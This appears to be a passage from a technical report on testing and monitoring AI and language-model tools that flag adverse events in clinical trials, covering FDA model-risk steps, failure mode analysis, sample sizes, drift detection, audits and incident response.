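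A warning about a particular output may work better than a justification of it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effects of the two cues because the physicians got both together. If all three models misjudged a wrong output, a green light might also make physicians more likely to accept it.

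### Second readers

A second reader helps most when the first tends to miss things. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists reviewed AI-drafted X-ray reports and made 369 distinct corrections. In 295 cases (80%), only one of the three made the correction, so a single reader would have left many corrections unmade. Some of the corrections may have been matters of taste or mistakes, since the radiologists agreed even less often on corrections to the original human reports.

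The benefit of using several reviewers depends on their making different mistakes. If three reviewers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote will be right about 90% of the time. If all three instead accept the suggestion of a system that is right 84% of the time, the vote will also be right 84% of the time, because it repeats the system's answer. The second reviewer should therefore work from the source record, without seeing the system's output or the first reviewer's decision.

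## Mapping failures before a system is used

Reviewers miss some errors even when they are looking for them, so before launch a sponsor needs to work out which errors a system is likely to make and what would stop each one. The main American guide to this work is the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). It covers AI that produces information for decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality.

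The guide is a draft and isn't binding. Drug Discovery News still listed it as not yet final in July 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared by late November. *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA's drug centre also plans supplementary guidance on software assurance for AI-based systems in manufacturing and clinical investigations. Anyone searching for either document may need to try "super intelligence", the term the FDA (2026) now uses for AI under an executive order.

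### The FDA's seven steps

Here is how the steps might look for a tool that flags possible liver injury in participants such as 1042:

1. Define the question: "Which participants may have a liver injury that the medical monitor should review within one working day?"
2. Define the context of use, meaning what the model does and what other evidence people will use. Here the model flags clinic notes, and the monitor also receives laboratory alerts and the sites' own reports.
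3. Assess the model risk.
4. Write a plan for showing that the model is good enough for this use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate.

If the evidence is too weak at the last step, the FDA suggests that the sponsor could bring in other evidence so that less depends on the model, test more rigorously, add development data or controls, change the modelling approach, or revise or reject the use. For the liver tool, the simplest fix might be a rule that flags any high ALT result.

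Step 4 is difficult for a sponsor that uses a commercial language model. The FDA recommends describing the data used to develop a model, including any pre-training data, in as much detail as the risk warrants, but suppliers rarely publish that information. The FDA also recommends test data that are independent of the development data, for example from another trial or health system. If a model was trained on much of the public internet, its training data may include published trials, so the safest test records are ones that have never been public.

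### Influence and consequence

Model risk combines two ratings. Model influence is how much the answer depends on the model compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the outcome of a wrong decision would be, taking into account how likely that outcome is.

In one of the FDA's two fictional examples, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, and every participant in earlier trials stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The sponsor now wants to use a model to pick low-risk participants who can go home. The model's influence is high because nothing else informs that choice. The consequence of an error is also high, because a participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from treatment. The model risk is therefore high.

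Drug B comes in vials, and a model checks images of them to see whether each is full enough. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from every batch, so the model's influence is low and the model risk is medium. The sampling doesn't change the consequence rating, because an underfilled vial is equally dangerous with or without it.

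A sponsor's liver tool resembles the vial checker for the records it flags, because a medical monitor makes the final decision on them. If the monitor never opens the other records and no other check covers them, the tool's output is the only basis for treating them as free of liver injury, and its influence on them is as high as in the Drug A example. An independent ALT rule would lower the tool's influence for hepatitis but not for pneumonitis, which no single laboratory value reveals. One tool can therefore have a different model risk for each kind of event.

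### Whether the draft covers a summarising tool

The FDA excludes drug discovery from the draft. It also excludes uses for "operational efficiencies", such as internal workflows, resource allocation and drafting a regulatory submission, as long as they don't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results. A summarising tool may fall on either side of that line:

| Use | Covered? | Reason |
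|---|---|---|
| Summarising the minutes of a planning meeting | Probably not | An error is unlikely to affect a participant or a result |
| Summarising a record for a monitor who won't read the original | Probably | An omission could delay the response to a harm |
| Choosing the order in which a monitor reads records | Probably | It looks like resource allocation, but a severe event could wait at the bottom of the list |
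| Drafting safety narratives for the final report | Unclear | Drafting is on the excluded list, but an invented biopsy could make the results less reliable |

The output must also support regulatory decision-making. The FDA's definition of this includes both its own decisions and what sponsors do to comply with its rules, so a sponsor's choice about whether to send an expedited safety report seems to qualify. The FDA encourages sponsors who are unsure to ask early.

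Experts at the Duke meeting classed all summarising as low-risk. Under the FDA's approach, the same summariser could be out of scope or high-risk, depending on how it is used.

### A map of one safety-review tool

The seven steps don't include a method for finding the ways a system could fail. Engineers often use failure mode and effects analysis for this. It began in aerospace, and hospitals later adopted it for surgical and pharmaceutical safety (Revesai and Mushiri, 2026, *Safety, Hallucination, and Failure Modes in Agentic Health AI*).

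A team divides the workflow into steps, preferably with somebody in the room who does each job. For the liver tool, the steps might be receiving the records, searching them, flagging events, writing the summary, reviewing the output and acting on it, plus any later update. At each step the team lists what could fail, why, what would happen next, what already prevents or catches the failure, and who is responsible for dealing with it. Here is one row for each of the five failure types:

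| Failure | Step and cause | Effect | Existing control | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive: pneumonitis | Flagging: the model misreads "considered, CT clear" | The investigator pauses a useful drug | The monitor opens the note first | Medical monitor |
| False negative: ALT of 190 | Receiving: the result is in a linked table that never reaches the system | The drug continues while the liver gets worse | A separate rule flags high ALT | Data manager |
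| Hallucinated finding: a biopsy | Writing: the template has a required "biopsy result" field | A suspicion looks confirmed | The monitor looks for a biopsy report | Developer |
| Source-attribution error: ALT linked to week 6 | Searching: two laboratory reports look almost the same | The monitor wrongly rules out a medicine started in week 7 | Software compares the visit in the claim with the visit in the report | Developer |
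| Silent drift: no more flags for raised ALT | Updating: the supplier replaces the model | Every site loses the same flag | None | The sponsor's system owner |

The "None" in the last row may be the most useful entry, because it shows the team what to build before launch. For example, the team could rerun a fixed set of records after every update.

The team should also check whether the existing controls could fail together. Suppose the tool and the ALT rule each miss 10% of raised results. If they fail for unrelated reasons, both will miss the same result only 1% of the time. But if the rule takes its ALT values from the same incomplete notes as the tool, one missing table could make both miss a result, and the rate of shared misses could be as high as 10%. Revesai and Mushiri describe this with the Swiss cheese model of accidents, in which each defence is a slice with holes and harm occurs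 when the holes line up. A rule that uses the laboratory's own data feed would be a better second defence.

A full map needs many more rows, because the same failure can start in several places. The system could lose participant 1042's ALT result when it receives the records, rank it too low in the search or leave it out of the summary, or a tired monitor could overlook it. The ALT rule would help in all of these cases, but only if somebody acts on its alert.

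Revesai and Mushiri propose using the method, together with the Swiss cheese model and human factors research, to govern health AI systems that carry out several steps on their own. Their preprint reviews 113 publications, but the proposal is not evidence that the method makes such systems safer. They also sort failures into seven categories. One is automation bias, so the scheme covers the reviewer as well as the software. No category is specifically for missed findings, although a loss of patient information would count as a "memory failure". A team that started from a ready-made list like this could overlook missed findings, the most dangerous failure in safety review, which is a good reason to start from the workflow.

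### Two failures that both score 60

A real map may have hundreds of rows, and the team has to decide which to deal with first. The usual method gives each failure a score from 1 to 10 for severity, for occurrence (how often it happens) and for detectability, where 10 means that people would almost never notice it in time. The team then multiplies the scores:

priority = severity × occurrence × detectability

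Suppose the tool could miss a case of hepatitis that then kills a participant. This failure has a severity of 10, an occurrence of 2 because it is rare, and a detectability of 3 because laboratory alerts would usually catch it. The tool could also file a mild rash under the wrong heading, with a severity of 3, an occurrence of 4 and a detectability of 5. Both failures score 60 (10 × 2 × 3 and 3 × 4 × 5). If the rash error were slightly more common, with an occurrence of 5, it would score 75 and the team would deal with it before the missed hepatitis.

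The scores are ranks, so multiplying them makes little sense. A death scored 10 for severity is worse than a misfiled rash scored 3, but the scores don't measure how much worse. Ties are also common, because the 1,000 possible combinations of scores give only 120 different products.

Detectability is the easiest score to get wrong. A team might lower it from 8 to 2 because "a physician reviews every output", which cuts the priority by three-quarters without changing the software. Yet the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study often gave up correct answers when the model contradicted them. A team should test whether reviewers catch the model's errors before assigning a low score. The FDA notes that some risk tools take detectability into account, but its own matrix uses only influence and consequence.

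A team can put severity first in several ways. The simplest is to sort failures by severity and use occurrence and detectability only to break ties, which always puts the fatal hepatitis above the rash. Another is a minimum rule, which requires a separate control and test for any failure that could kill or permanently injure somebody, whatever its other scores. The team can also agree in advance on a table that ranks each combination of scores, so that a rare but fatal failure never ranks below "medium".

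Where the team has real rates, it can replace the scores with expected numbers. Suppose 10 participants in a trial will develop severe hepatitis, the tool misses 20% of cases, and the other checks miss 30% of those. The team should expect 0.6 unnoticed cases (10 × 0.2 × 0.3). If it also expects five misfiled rashes, it can compare the two failures directly, and most physicians could easily decide which is more serious.

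When severity comes first in the ranking, it is more useful to rate the worst outcome that is reasonably likely than the worst one possible. Almost any error in a safety tool could lead to a death after enough unlucky events, and if every row has a severity of 10, the ranking depends entirely on the other scores.

### Turning the map into tests

Each row of the map should lead to at least one test:

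| Test | What the tester does | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted error | Adds an ALT of 190 to a copy of an event-free file | False negatives |
| Clean record | Runs the original, unaltered file | False positives and hallucinated findings |
| Rare serious event | Collects cases from several trials | Misses that an ordinary sample would not include |
| Altered identifier | Puts participant 1024's laboratory report in 1042's file | Source-attribution errors |
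| Repeated run | Runs the same file ten times | Errors that come and go |
| Site and subgroup results | Scores each site and group separately | Failures hidden by a good average |

Each record with an inserted error works best when paired with a clean copy that differs in only that one fact. If the error is in an ALT (liver enzyme) result and the system flags both copies, it may not have responded to that result at all. The test also needs many clean records. Even if a system raises no false flags on 300 of them, its actual false-positive rate could be as high as 1%, which would still matter when the event being flagged is rare.

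Testing a system on rare events requires larger samples than many teams expect. A system has to find 29 out of 29 events before a tester can be 95% confident that its sensitivity is above 90%, because a system with a sensitivity of exactly 90% would find all 29 about 5% of the time (0.9^29). If one miss is allowed, the test needs 46 events. At the rate of myocarditis Sun and colleagues found, a tester would need about 3,600 hospital admissions to get 29 cases. Even a system with a true sensitivity of 95% would pass the 29-event test only 23% of the time.

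Testers should change the participant number on a laboratory report and check that the system stops attributing the result to the original participant. In a separate test, they should change only the hospital's name and check that the medical finding stays the same. A system that passes the first test but fails the second may be relying on details unrelated to the participant's health.

Running a system repeatedly on the same records can reveal errors it makes only some of the time. If it misses an event in one run out of ten, a single run usually won't show the problem, but ten runs have a 65% chance of including at least one miss. Repeated runs don't replace additional records, though, because ten runs on 29 events still test the system on only 29 events.

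An average can hide a serious problem in a small group. Suppose a system finds 171 of 180 events in English notes (95%) and 11 of 20 in translated ones (55%). Its overall sensitivity is 91%. With only 20 translated cases, the true figure for that group could be from about 32% to 77%, so the tester should collect more of them before deciding how bad the problem is. Regulators may come to expect separate results for each group. Mondaq's *FDA’s AI In Early Phase Clinical Trials RFI*, a legal commentary on an FDA request for comments in 2026, interprets the agency's questions as a sign of interest in how tools behave across sites and subgroups.

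When people will review the outputs, the FDA recommends testing the people and the model together. Revesai and Mushiri give an index that could help:

automation bias index = (acceptance of AI advice − acceptance of human advice) ÷ acceptance of human advice

The advice should be equivalent in both cases, with only the label changed. If reviewers accept 90% of recommendations labelled as AI and 75% of those labelled as a colleague's, the index is 0.2. A safety team would learn more from calculating the index on recommendations with planted errors, because accepting good advice isn't a fault.

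### Setting the limits before testing

The FDA recommends stricter acceptance criteria for riskier models but leaves the numbers to the sponsor. For the liver tool, a team might write down these limits before it runs any tests:

- The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity to severe liver events is at least 80%.
- The tool raises no more than 30 false flags per 1,000 clean records.
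- The tool attributes no laboratory result to the wrong participant in 300 attempts.
- The results for every site and language with enough events meet the same sensitivity limit.

The wording of a limit can determine whether a tool passes. Suppose the tool finds 55 of 60 severe events (92%), with a confidence interval from about 82% to 97%. It would meet the first limit above and a limit of "at least 90% sensitivity", but not one that required the lower end of the interval to reach 90%. A team that chose among these rules after seeing the result could justify either passing or failing the tool.

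Luck can also make a weak system look acceptable. If a team tries five versions of a prompt, each with a true sensitivity of 85% and independent errors, the best will score about 90% on 60 events by chance alone. The team should choose the prompt and threshold on one set of records and run the final test on another. If it changes a limit later, the explanation belongs in step 6 of the FDA's framework.

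### Inserted errors in ten synthetic trials

In *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation*, Lu, Zheng and Han (2026) used inserted errors and clean copies to test PROVE, a tool that checks the statistical tables and listings in trial reports. Lu and Zheng work for the drug company Daiichi Sankyo, and Han for Bristol Myers Squibb.

PROVE uses a language model to interpret the wording of a table and ordinary code to check the numbers. If a table gave 30 out of 120 participants as 20%, the code would recalculate the figure as 25% and report the difference. Some checks need two tables, and one may have "ALT increased" where the other has "liver enzyme elevation". The language model is meant to recognise that such labels may refer to the same thing, so that the code can compare the counts.

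The team generated ten synthetic versions of a lung cancer trial, from the raw data to the finished tables. It kept a clean copy of each and made another with 15 inserted discrepancies, such as wrong percentages, impossible confidence intervals and counts that differed between tables. When the tables used the labels that PROVE expected, every automated version, with or without a language model, classified all the clean and altered packages correctly.

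The team then reworded some of the labels and compared four ways of matching them. It also gave seven of the ten packages to biostatisticians, one package each. These are the average results on the packages with inserted errors:

| Method | Reported findings that were right | Inserted errors found |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exact wording | 98.6% | 52.7% |
| Similar spelling | 98.8% | 58.8% |
| Similar meaning, from a small embedding model | 98.6% | 52.7% |
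| Language model (ChatGPT 5.2) | 100% | 99.3% |
| Manual review | 52.6% | 46.7% |

The version that used a language model missed only one error. The other three automated versions mostly missed errors that depended on recognising a statistic or connecting two tables. All four used the same code to check the numbers, so the gain came from matching the labels. This is good evidence for using a language model to interpret labels, but it doesn't show that the model could check the numbers itself.

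The false-alarm results are encouraging but come from a small sample. None of the ten clean packages produced a false alarm, but the true share of clean packages that would could still be as high as 26%. All ten came from the same generator, so they were probably more alike than ten real trials would be. The main results for the reworded labels cover only the packages with inserted errors, but most of the numbers in those packages were correct, and the version with the language model reported none of the correct numbers as errors.

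The comparison with people is weaker. The biostatisticians had to spend at least 15 minutes on a package and could spend up to 60. They could write their own checks in statistical software but could not use AI. The share of errors they found ranged from 20% to 67%. Many of their false positives were plausible suspicions about numbers near an inserted error, which were scored as wrong. Lu and colleagues describe this as a realistic test of quality control under time pressure, not of a full review in which a second programmer recreates the tables independently. The comparison does not show that PROVE would outperform that kind of review.

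The most important limit is that the team inserted only the kinds of errors that PROVE's rules were built to detect. If those rules covered only 60% of the errors in real reports (an invented figure), PROVE would find about 60% of all errors even if it found 99.3% of the covered ones. If site staff had typed participant 1042's ALT as 109 instead of 190, the tables could all still agree, and PROVE would have no discrepancy to find.

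A separate team could write the errors without seeing the rules, which would make the test harder. Lu and colleagues also plan to use logs from past quality checks and published corrections. They cite corrections in FDA advisory committee documents as evidence that a sponsor's normal checks can miss wrong arithmetic and denominators.

Synthetic tables are tidier than real ones, which may have merged cells, unusual layouts or footnotes that change who counts in a denominator. A second stage of testing on real records is therefore necessary. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a similar sequence that the FDA's device centre is considering, in which developers test a product on benchmarks and then confirm the results clinically. For a trial tool, the second stage could be a silent deployment like Gallifant and colleagues',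 in which performance was weaker than it had been on the old notes.

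## Monitoring a system in use

A system that passed its tests before launch can still fail later. Each type of failure leaves a different trace, so a sponsor needs several kinds of check:

| Failure | Signal | How to obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | Share of flags that reviewers reject | Reviewers record a verdict on every flag |
| False negative | Events in unflagged records | Reviewers read a random sample of those records |
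| Hallucinated finding | Claims with no support in the file | Reviewers check every claim in a sample of summaries |
| Source-attribution error | Links to the wrong record | Software compares the participant, visit and version on every link; reviewers read a sample of the passages |
| Silent drift | Changed results on the same cases, or changed inputs | Software reruns fixed test cases and tracks input statistics |

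False positives are the easiest errors to track, because reviewers look at the flags anyway. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* lists excessive alerts and frequent overrides among the practical warning signs. A second person should recheck some of the rejected flags, in case reviewers have dismissed real events.

Detecting hallucinated findings takes a reasonably large sample. If 2% of summaries contain one, a random sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one such summary. If the sample contains none, the rate could still be as high as 3%. Misses are rarer and much harder to measure.

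### An audit of 300 unflagged notes

In the earlier monthly example, a system processes 10,000 notes, flags 585 and misses 10 of the 100 events. Those ten are somewhere among 9,415 unflagged notes. If a reviewer reads 300 of these at random, the audit will probably find nothing:

chance of finding no misses ≈ (1 − 300 ÷ 9,415)^10 = 72%

The sponsor might take that as good news. But the highest miss rate that is still compatible with an empty audit, at 95% confidence, is:

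1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If as many as about 1% of the 9,415 notes contain an event the system missed, it missed about 94 events. It found 90, so its sensitivity could be as low as 90 ÷ (90 + 94), or 49%. The audit is also unreliable at detecting a drop in sensitivity. If sensitivity fell to 70% and the system missed 30 events, the reviewer would still have a 38% chance of finding none of them.

A bigger audit could show that sensitivity is at least 80%, but the reviewer would have to read about 1,250 notes without finding a miss. That would take about 149 hours at the 428 seconds per note that Gallifant and colleagues measured for work by hand. The audit would probably still fail to show 80% sensitivity, because with ten real misses the reviewer has a 76% chance of finding at least one.

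These figures also assume that the reviewer never overlooks an event. CIOMS warns that people are more likely to miss very rare errors than frequent ones, and here only about one unflagged note in 940 contains an event. The sponsor can measure how often the reviewer misses events by mixing in notes known to contain them. If the reviewer finds only 80% of those events, an audit of 300 notes that finds none is consistent with the system having a sensitivity as low as 43%.

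Reading the riskiest notes first improves the odds. Suppose 900 of the unflagged notes mention steroids or an abnormal laboratory result, and eight of the ten misses are among them. A reviewer who reads 200 of the 900 has an 87% chance of finding at least one. To estimate the total number of misses, the sponsor weights each group by its size:

estimated misses = sum over groups of (notes in group × misses found ÷ notes read)

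If the reviewer finds two misses in the 200 risky notes and none in 100 of the other 8,515, the estimate is nine misses. But the larger group could still contain up to about 250. Targeting risky notes therefore helps the reviewer find examples of what the system misses, but provides little evidence that misses are rare.

Radiology has the same problem when AI reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that the usual discrepancy audits are no longer available, and suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI labelled normal. It says that reports of harm are not an adequate substitute, because people rarely report problems with medical devices.

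### One hundred known events

Testing the system on events that the sponsor already knows about is much more efficient. Suppose the sponsor keeps 100 notes that each record a confirmed event, and regularly reruns the system on them. With a sensitivity of 90%, the system should find about 90 of the events, with a standard deviation of 3. At 70%, it should find about 70, with a standard deviation of 4.6.

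An alarm at 80 or fewer clearly separates a system with 90% sensitivity from one with 70%. The 90% system would score that low on only about one in 500 such sets of 100 notes, while the 70% system would do so on 99% of them. Scores should vary even less when the same 100 notes are run again, so a fall from 90 to 84 is already a reason to check which notes' results changed.

CIOMS gives the example of checking known pairs of inputs and outputs whenever a system changes. Running this check weekly as well is sensible, because suppliers may change a model without notice. The pairs also need to include notes with no event to flag, to test for false flags.

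Testing on a fixed set of cases can't show that the system is receiving new kinds of input. If a hospital moves its ALT results from its notes into a linked table, the 100 stored notes still have the results in the text, so the score stays at 90 while the system misses real events. A protocol amendment may also make the stored answers wrong.

The set is also likely to be too easy, because it contains only events that somebody found. CIOMS makes a similar point about test sets that developers enrich by searching for likely cases, and *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition* (Noren, Meldau and Ellenius, 2025) discusses it more fully. A score of 90 is therefore better evidence that nothing has changed than that the true sensitivity is 90%. CIOMS recommends prioritising samples specific to a known change, such as the first notes written in a new template.

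### Control charts

A control chart shows whether a monthly figure has moved further than chance would explain. The usual limits for a proportion are:

average ± 3 × √[average × (1 − average) ÷ number of notes]

The system normally flags 585 of 10,000 notes (5.85%), so the chart's limits are 515 and 655 flags (5.15% and 6.55%). If the false-positive rate rose from 5% to 7%, the total would rise to 783 and the chart would show the change at once. But the fall in sensitivity from 90% to 70% would only lower the total to 565, which is well inside the limits, so the chart would not show it.

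Even the count of confirmed events, which falls from 90 to 70, would stay inside its limits of about 62 and 118. A cumulative chart can detect the fall sooner because it adds up small shortfalls:

running total = previous total + 80 − this month's confirmed events (or zero, if the result is negative)

The 80 is halfway between the normal count and the count that would worry the sponsor. An alarm at 24, about two and a half standard deviations, would rarely occur by chance. Suppose sensitivity falls at the start of month 3:

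| Month | Confirmed events | Running total |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 88 | 0 |
| 2 | 93 | 0 |
| 3 | 72 | 8 |
| 4 | 68 | 20 |
| 5 | 71 | 29 |

The alarm comes at the end of month 5, after the system has missed about 60 extra events. Someone then has to find out whether the system got worse or the participants had fewer events. If the system got worse, running the known cases through it every week would probably have caught the problem in the first week of month 3, and would have ruled out fewer events as the explanation.

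### Measuring the inputs

Input statistics can show that the records have changed before anyone knows the right answers. Guan and colleagues describe the general method. Software compares a recent window of data with a reference period, calculates a measure of the difference, and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold. One common measure is the population stability index:

index = sum over categories of (current share − reference share) × ln(current share ÷ reference share)

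Suppose 20 sites each contribute 500 notes a month, and 40% of the notes contain an ALT value. One site adopts the linked table, and its share falls to 2%. The index for that site is 1.3, far above the 0.25 that a common rule of thumb treats as a large shift. But across all 20 sites the share falls only to 38.1%, and the index is about 0.0015, so the sponsor has to calculate the index for each site separately. Other useful measures are note length, language, empty fields and the number of documents per participant.

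The outputs can provide similar clues. Guan and colleagues suggest tracking how often a model predicts each category and how confident it is. *TRIAGE*, which discusses how to assess clinical AI, recommends combining such indirect measures with periodic retesting on newly collected patients. Retesting matters because an index shows only that the notes differ. A site that starts to enrol older participants might have a high index even though the system works well there, and a protocol amendment can make previously correct answers wrong without changing the index.

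### Two versions on the same notes

When a supplier announces a new version, the sponsor can run it beside the old one on live notes, as a silent deployment. Reviewers then examine only the notes on which the versions disagree. For the monthly example, the result might be:

| | Real events | False flags | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both versions flag | 66 | 434 | 500 |
| Only the old version flags | 24 | 61 | 85 |
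| Only the new version flags | 4 | 61 | 65 |

By reading 150 notes instead of 10,000, the reviewers learn that the new version finds 20 fewer events. They should not know which version produced which flag. McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain the difference:

(24 − 4)² ÷ (24 + 4) = 14.3

If the versions were equally good, a value above 3.84 would occur only about 5% of the time, so this is strong evidence that the new version is worse. The comparison gives no information about the six events that both versions missed. The sponsor also needs access to the old version, so it has to finish the comparison before the supplier shuts that version down.

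### Waiting for the final safety data

At an interim analysis or the end of a trial, the sponsor has a cleaned list of adverse events to compare with the system's original outputs. The sponsor saves those outputs unchanged, matches each event on the list to a flag by participant, diagnosis and date, and calculates:

sensitivity = listed events that the system flagged at the time ÷ all listed events

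Only events that reached the list independently of the system should count towards its sensitivity. An event that a site added because of a flag would automatically count as detected. If sites reported 60 events without seeing any flags and the system flagged 54 of them, its sensitivity would be 90%, with a confidence interval of about 80% to 95%. If it flagged only 42, its sensitivity would be 70%, with an interval of about 58% to 80%.

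Sensitivity measured against a list of events reported by sites may be too high, because sites tend to report severe, well-documented events, which are probably also easier for the system to find. The measurement also comes late. If sensitivity falls from 90% to 70% and the list is ready six months later, the system will have missed 120 more of the 600 events in that period than it would have at 90%.

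### Dividing the work

Safety review seems to need at least a fixed set of test cases, input statistics for each site, and people who read current notes that the system did not flag. The test cases reveal changes in the system, and the statistics reveal changes in its input. The readers are needed to catch what neither covers, such as a change in meaning or a harm that nobody anticipated.

An audit of 300 notes a month takes about 36 hours at Gallifant and colleagues' speed. A reasonable split would be 100 notes from sites that have recently changed something, 100 high-risk notes and 100 notes chosen at random. The random notes are too few to give a precise estimate of sensitivity in any one month, but they add up to 1,200 over a year. The final safety data can then correct the estimate.

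### AI systems that monitor other AI systems

People can't read everything, so experts at the Duke Clinical Research Institute meeting in January 2026 proposed supervisory AI agents. These would run beside the main model, watch for drift, assess its output quality and alert a person when a measure crosses a preset threshold. The meeting brief gives no measurements and acknowledges that the agents could make the system more complex and fragile and need research of their own.

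Stanford HAI describes a radiology system in which five independent models examine the same brain scan as a commercial product that looks for bleeding. The degree of agreement indicates how far to trust the product's answer. This method needs no access to the product's internals, which helps a sponsor that rents a language model. But the researchers tested it on brain scans, not trial notes, and they say uncertainty is only one aspect of oversight. A flawed input can also lead to a wrong answer.

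As with human reviewers, agreement is reassuring only if the models make different mistakes. Suppose the main system misses 10% of events and the monitor misses 20%. The chance that both miss the same event is:

p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and r is the correlation between the misses. If r is zero, both systems miss the same 2% of events, so the monitor finds eight of the main system's ten misses. If r is 0.5, they miss the same 8%, and the monitor finds only two. With a false-positive rate of 5%, the monitor would also wrongly flag about 470 notes that contain no event and that the main system had left unflagged.

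Two systems are likely to make errors on the same cases when they use related models, similar prompts or the same incomplete notes. One supplier update could also change both at once, and they might then agree more often but find fewer events.

CIOMS recommends that a language model used as a judge be a different model from the one it evaluates, and says people usually need to calibrate the judge. The most informative test is to give the judge known events that the main system missed and count how many it finds. The 100 fixed cases would supply only about ten such events. If the judge found eight of ten, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%, so the sponsor would need to collect many more missed events.

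Simple software may be better for detecting drift. A script that reruns fixed cases and counts correct answers has little in common with a language model, so it is unlikely to fail in the same way.

### Responding to a detected failure

Suppose the weekly score on the 100 known events falls from 91 to 72. The sponsor then needs a procedure it has already agreed on:

1. Trigger. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate warning and stop thresholds. For this system, a score of 81 to 84 could prompt a repeat run and a look at the changed cases. A score of 80 or lower could stop anyone from treating an unflagged note as safe.
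2. Containment. The sponsor returns to the previous version if it still works, or sends more records to human reviewers. For a system that fails to recognise serious cases, CIOMS suggests reviewing every case it classed as non-serious until somebody understands the fault. Simply switching the system off would lose the 70% of events it still finds, so the sponsor needs a replacement ready.
3. Review of past outputs. Staff go back to the last test the system passed, rerun every note since then on a working version, and examine the differences. They also look for missed events that should have gone to a regulator, and for faulty summaries that somebody copied into other documents.
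4. Correction. The repair depends on the cause. A missing laboratory table needs a new data connection, while a supplier's update may need a different prompt or model. *High Time for Pathology AI* treats retraining as an option after an investigation, not an automatic response.
5. Retest and restart. The repaired system has to pass the original fixed cases, the cases that revealed the failure, and fresh notes that nobody used to design the repair. CIOMS says the organisation may need to document its criteria for bringing a system back. A period of heavier review after the restart would show whether the repair works on live data.

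Containment can take a lot of work. Reading all 9,415 unflagged notes from one month by hand would take about 1,100 hours, so a sponsor without a previous version of the system or a reliable rule to fall back on may have to check for the most dangerous events first.

Frequent testing reduces the number of missed events that staff have to go back and find. If the system misses 20 extra events a month, a weekly test leaves about five to find. With a quarterly test, there could be 60, and some of the participants who had those events may have continued on a drug that was harming them.

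### Monitoring programmes in use

Most published work on monitoring recommends practices rather than describing those in use. Bhagavathula and Williams write that health systems rarely track clinical AI for drift after deployment, and urge sponsors and research sites to get a contractual right to audit the tools they use. The use cases in the CIOMS report give a better idea of what organisations do, though CIOMS cautions that these cases predate its guidance and may not follow it.

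The most thorough monitoring is of a translation system for side-effect reports, in use since 2021. Human translators check every output, and the company also checks a sample of the finished cases. The team tracks each language's BLEU score, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely a machine translation matches reference translations. Fewer than 10% of outputs now need correction, and the team is considering checking only a sample of outputs instead of all of them.

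Sampling would track that overall correction rate well enough, but it could easily miss a rare, dangerous error, such as turning "no hepatitis" into "hepatitis". If that happened in one report in 1,000, a sample of 300 would have only a 26% chance of including one. The BLEU score might barely change, because nearly all the words would still match.

Another company uses OpenAI models to search and summarise a large store of safety documents. Users check the results and send feedback to the developers, but the company has collected no formal metrics. In a proof of concept, a third company had GPT-4 extract data from incoming case reports. Staff checked every output and corrected an average of 2.4 of the 69.4 data points per case, but the test doesn't show how the system would be monitored in routine use.

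The example with the least human supervision also handles the largest volume. A regulator, which CIOMS does not name, uses software to find duplicates among the roughly 8,000 reports it receives each day, and excludes those duplicates from its statistical searches for new harms. In early research, the algorithm found 77% of known duplicate pairs in one dataset and 13% in another. Later versions did better, and medical reviewers labelled 2,300 reports to validate the final pipeline. Reviewers can correct duplicate groups when they examine a series of cases, but people can't check the full daily output. CIOMS reports that the regulator still has no solid quality-assurance plan for the software, although periodic audits are planned.

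*Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools* describes a cancer care model that ran in a silent deployment for 77 days. The model can stay in production only if its AUC remains within 0.10 of the validated value, both overall and in each patient group. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who doesn't. The margin is generous, since a model validated at 0.85 could fall to 0.76 and remain in use.

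None of these accounts reports sensitivity measured by routinely checking unflagged records in a running trial. Gallifant and colleagues' silent deployment came closest, but it was a three-month study rather than a permanent programme.

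## Records and rules that make failures traceable

Suppose an inspector visits the sponsor 18 months after participant 1042's week-9 visit. The participant went into hospital with hepatitis in week 14, and the inspector asks why nobody acted on the ALT of 190 U/L. The value was in the laboratory report, and the sponsor was using an AI system to flag possible liver injury.

The sponsor has to get the answer from records that the system saved at the time, because running the file again may not reproduce the miss. The supplier may have retired the model, and even the same model can give a different output. If the model misses this result in one run out of ten, a single rerun has a 90% chance of flagging it, which would wrongly suggest that the system couldn't have missed it. Fixing the random numbers that software uses to choose a model's words can make outputs repeatable, but CIOMS warns that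 this may not be possible with proprietary models.

### Seven records behind one missed result

| Record | Question it answers about the ALT of 190 | What nobody can trace without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input, with source versions | Was the final laboratory report in the file when the system ran? | Whether a false negative came from missing data or from the system |
| Model and prompt versions | Which model processed the file, and with what instructions? | Silent drift after an update |
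| Settings | What were the threshold and the limits on text? | False positives and false negatives caused by a changed setting |
| Retrieved passages | Did the search pass the report to the model? | Where a source-attribution error or a miss began |
| Raw output | Did the model mention ALT before anyone edited the text? | Whether the model or an editor added a hallucinated finding |
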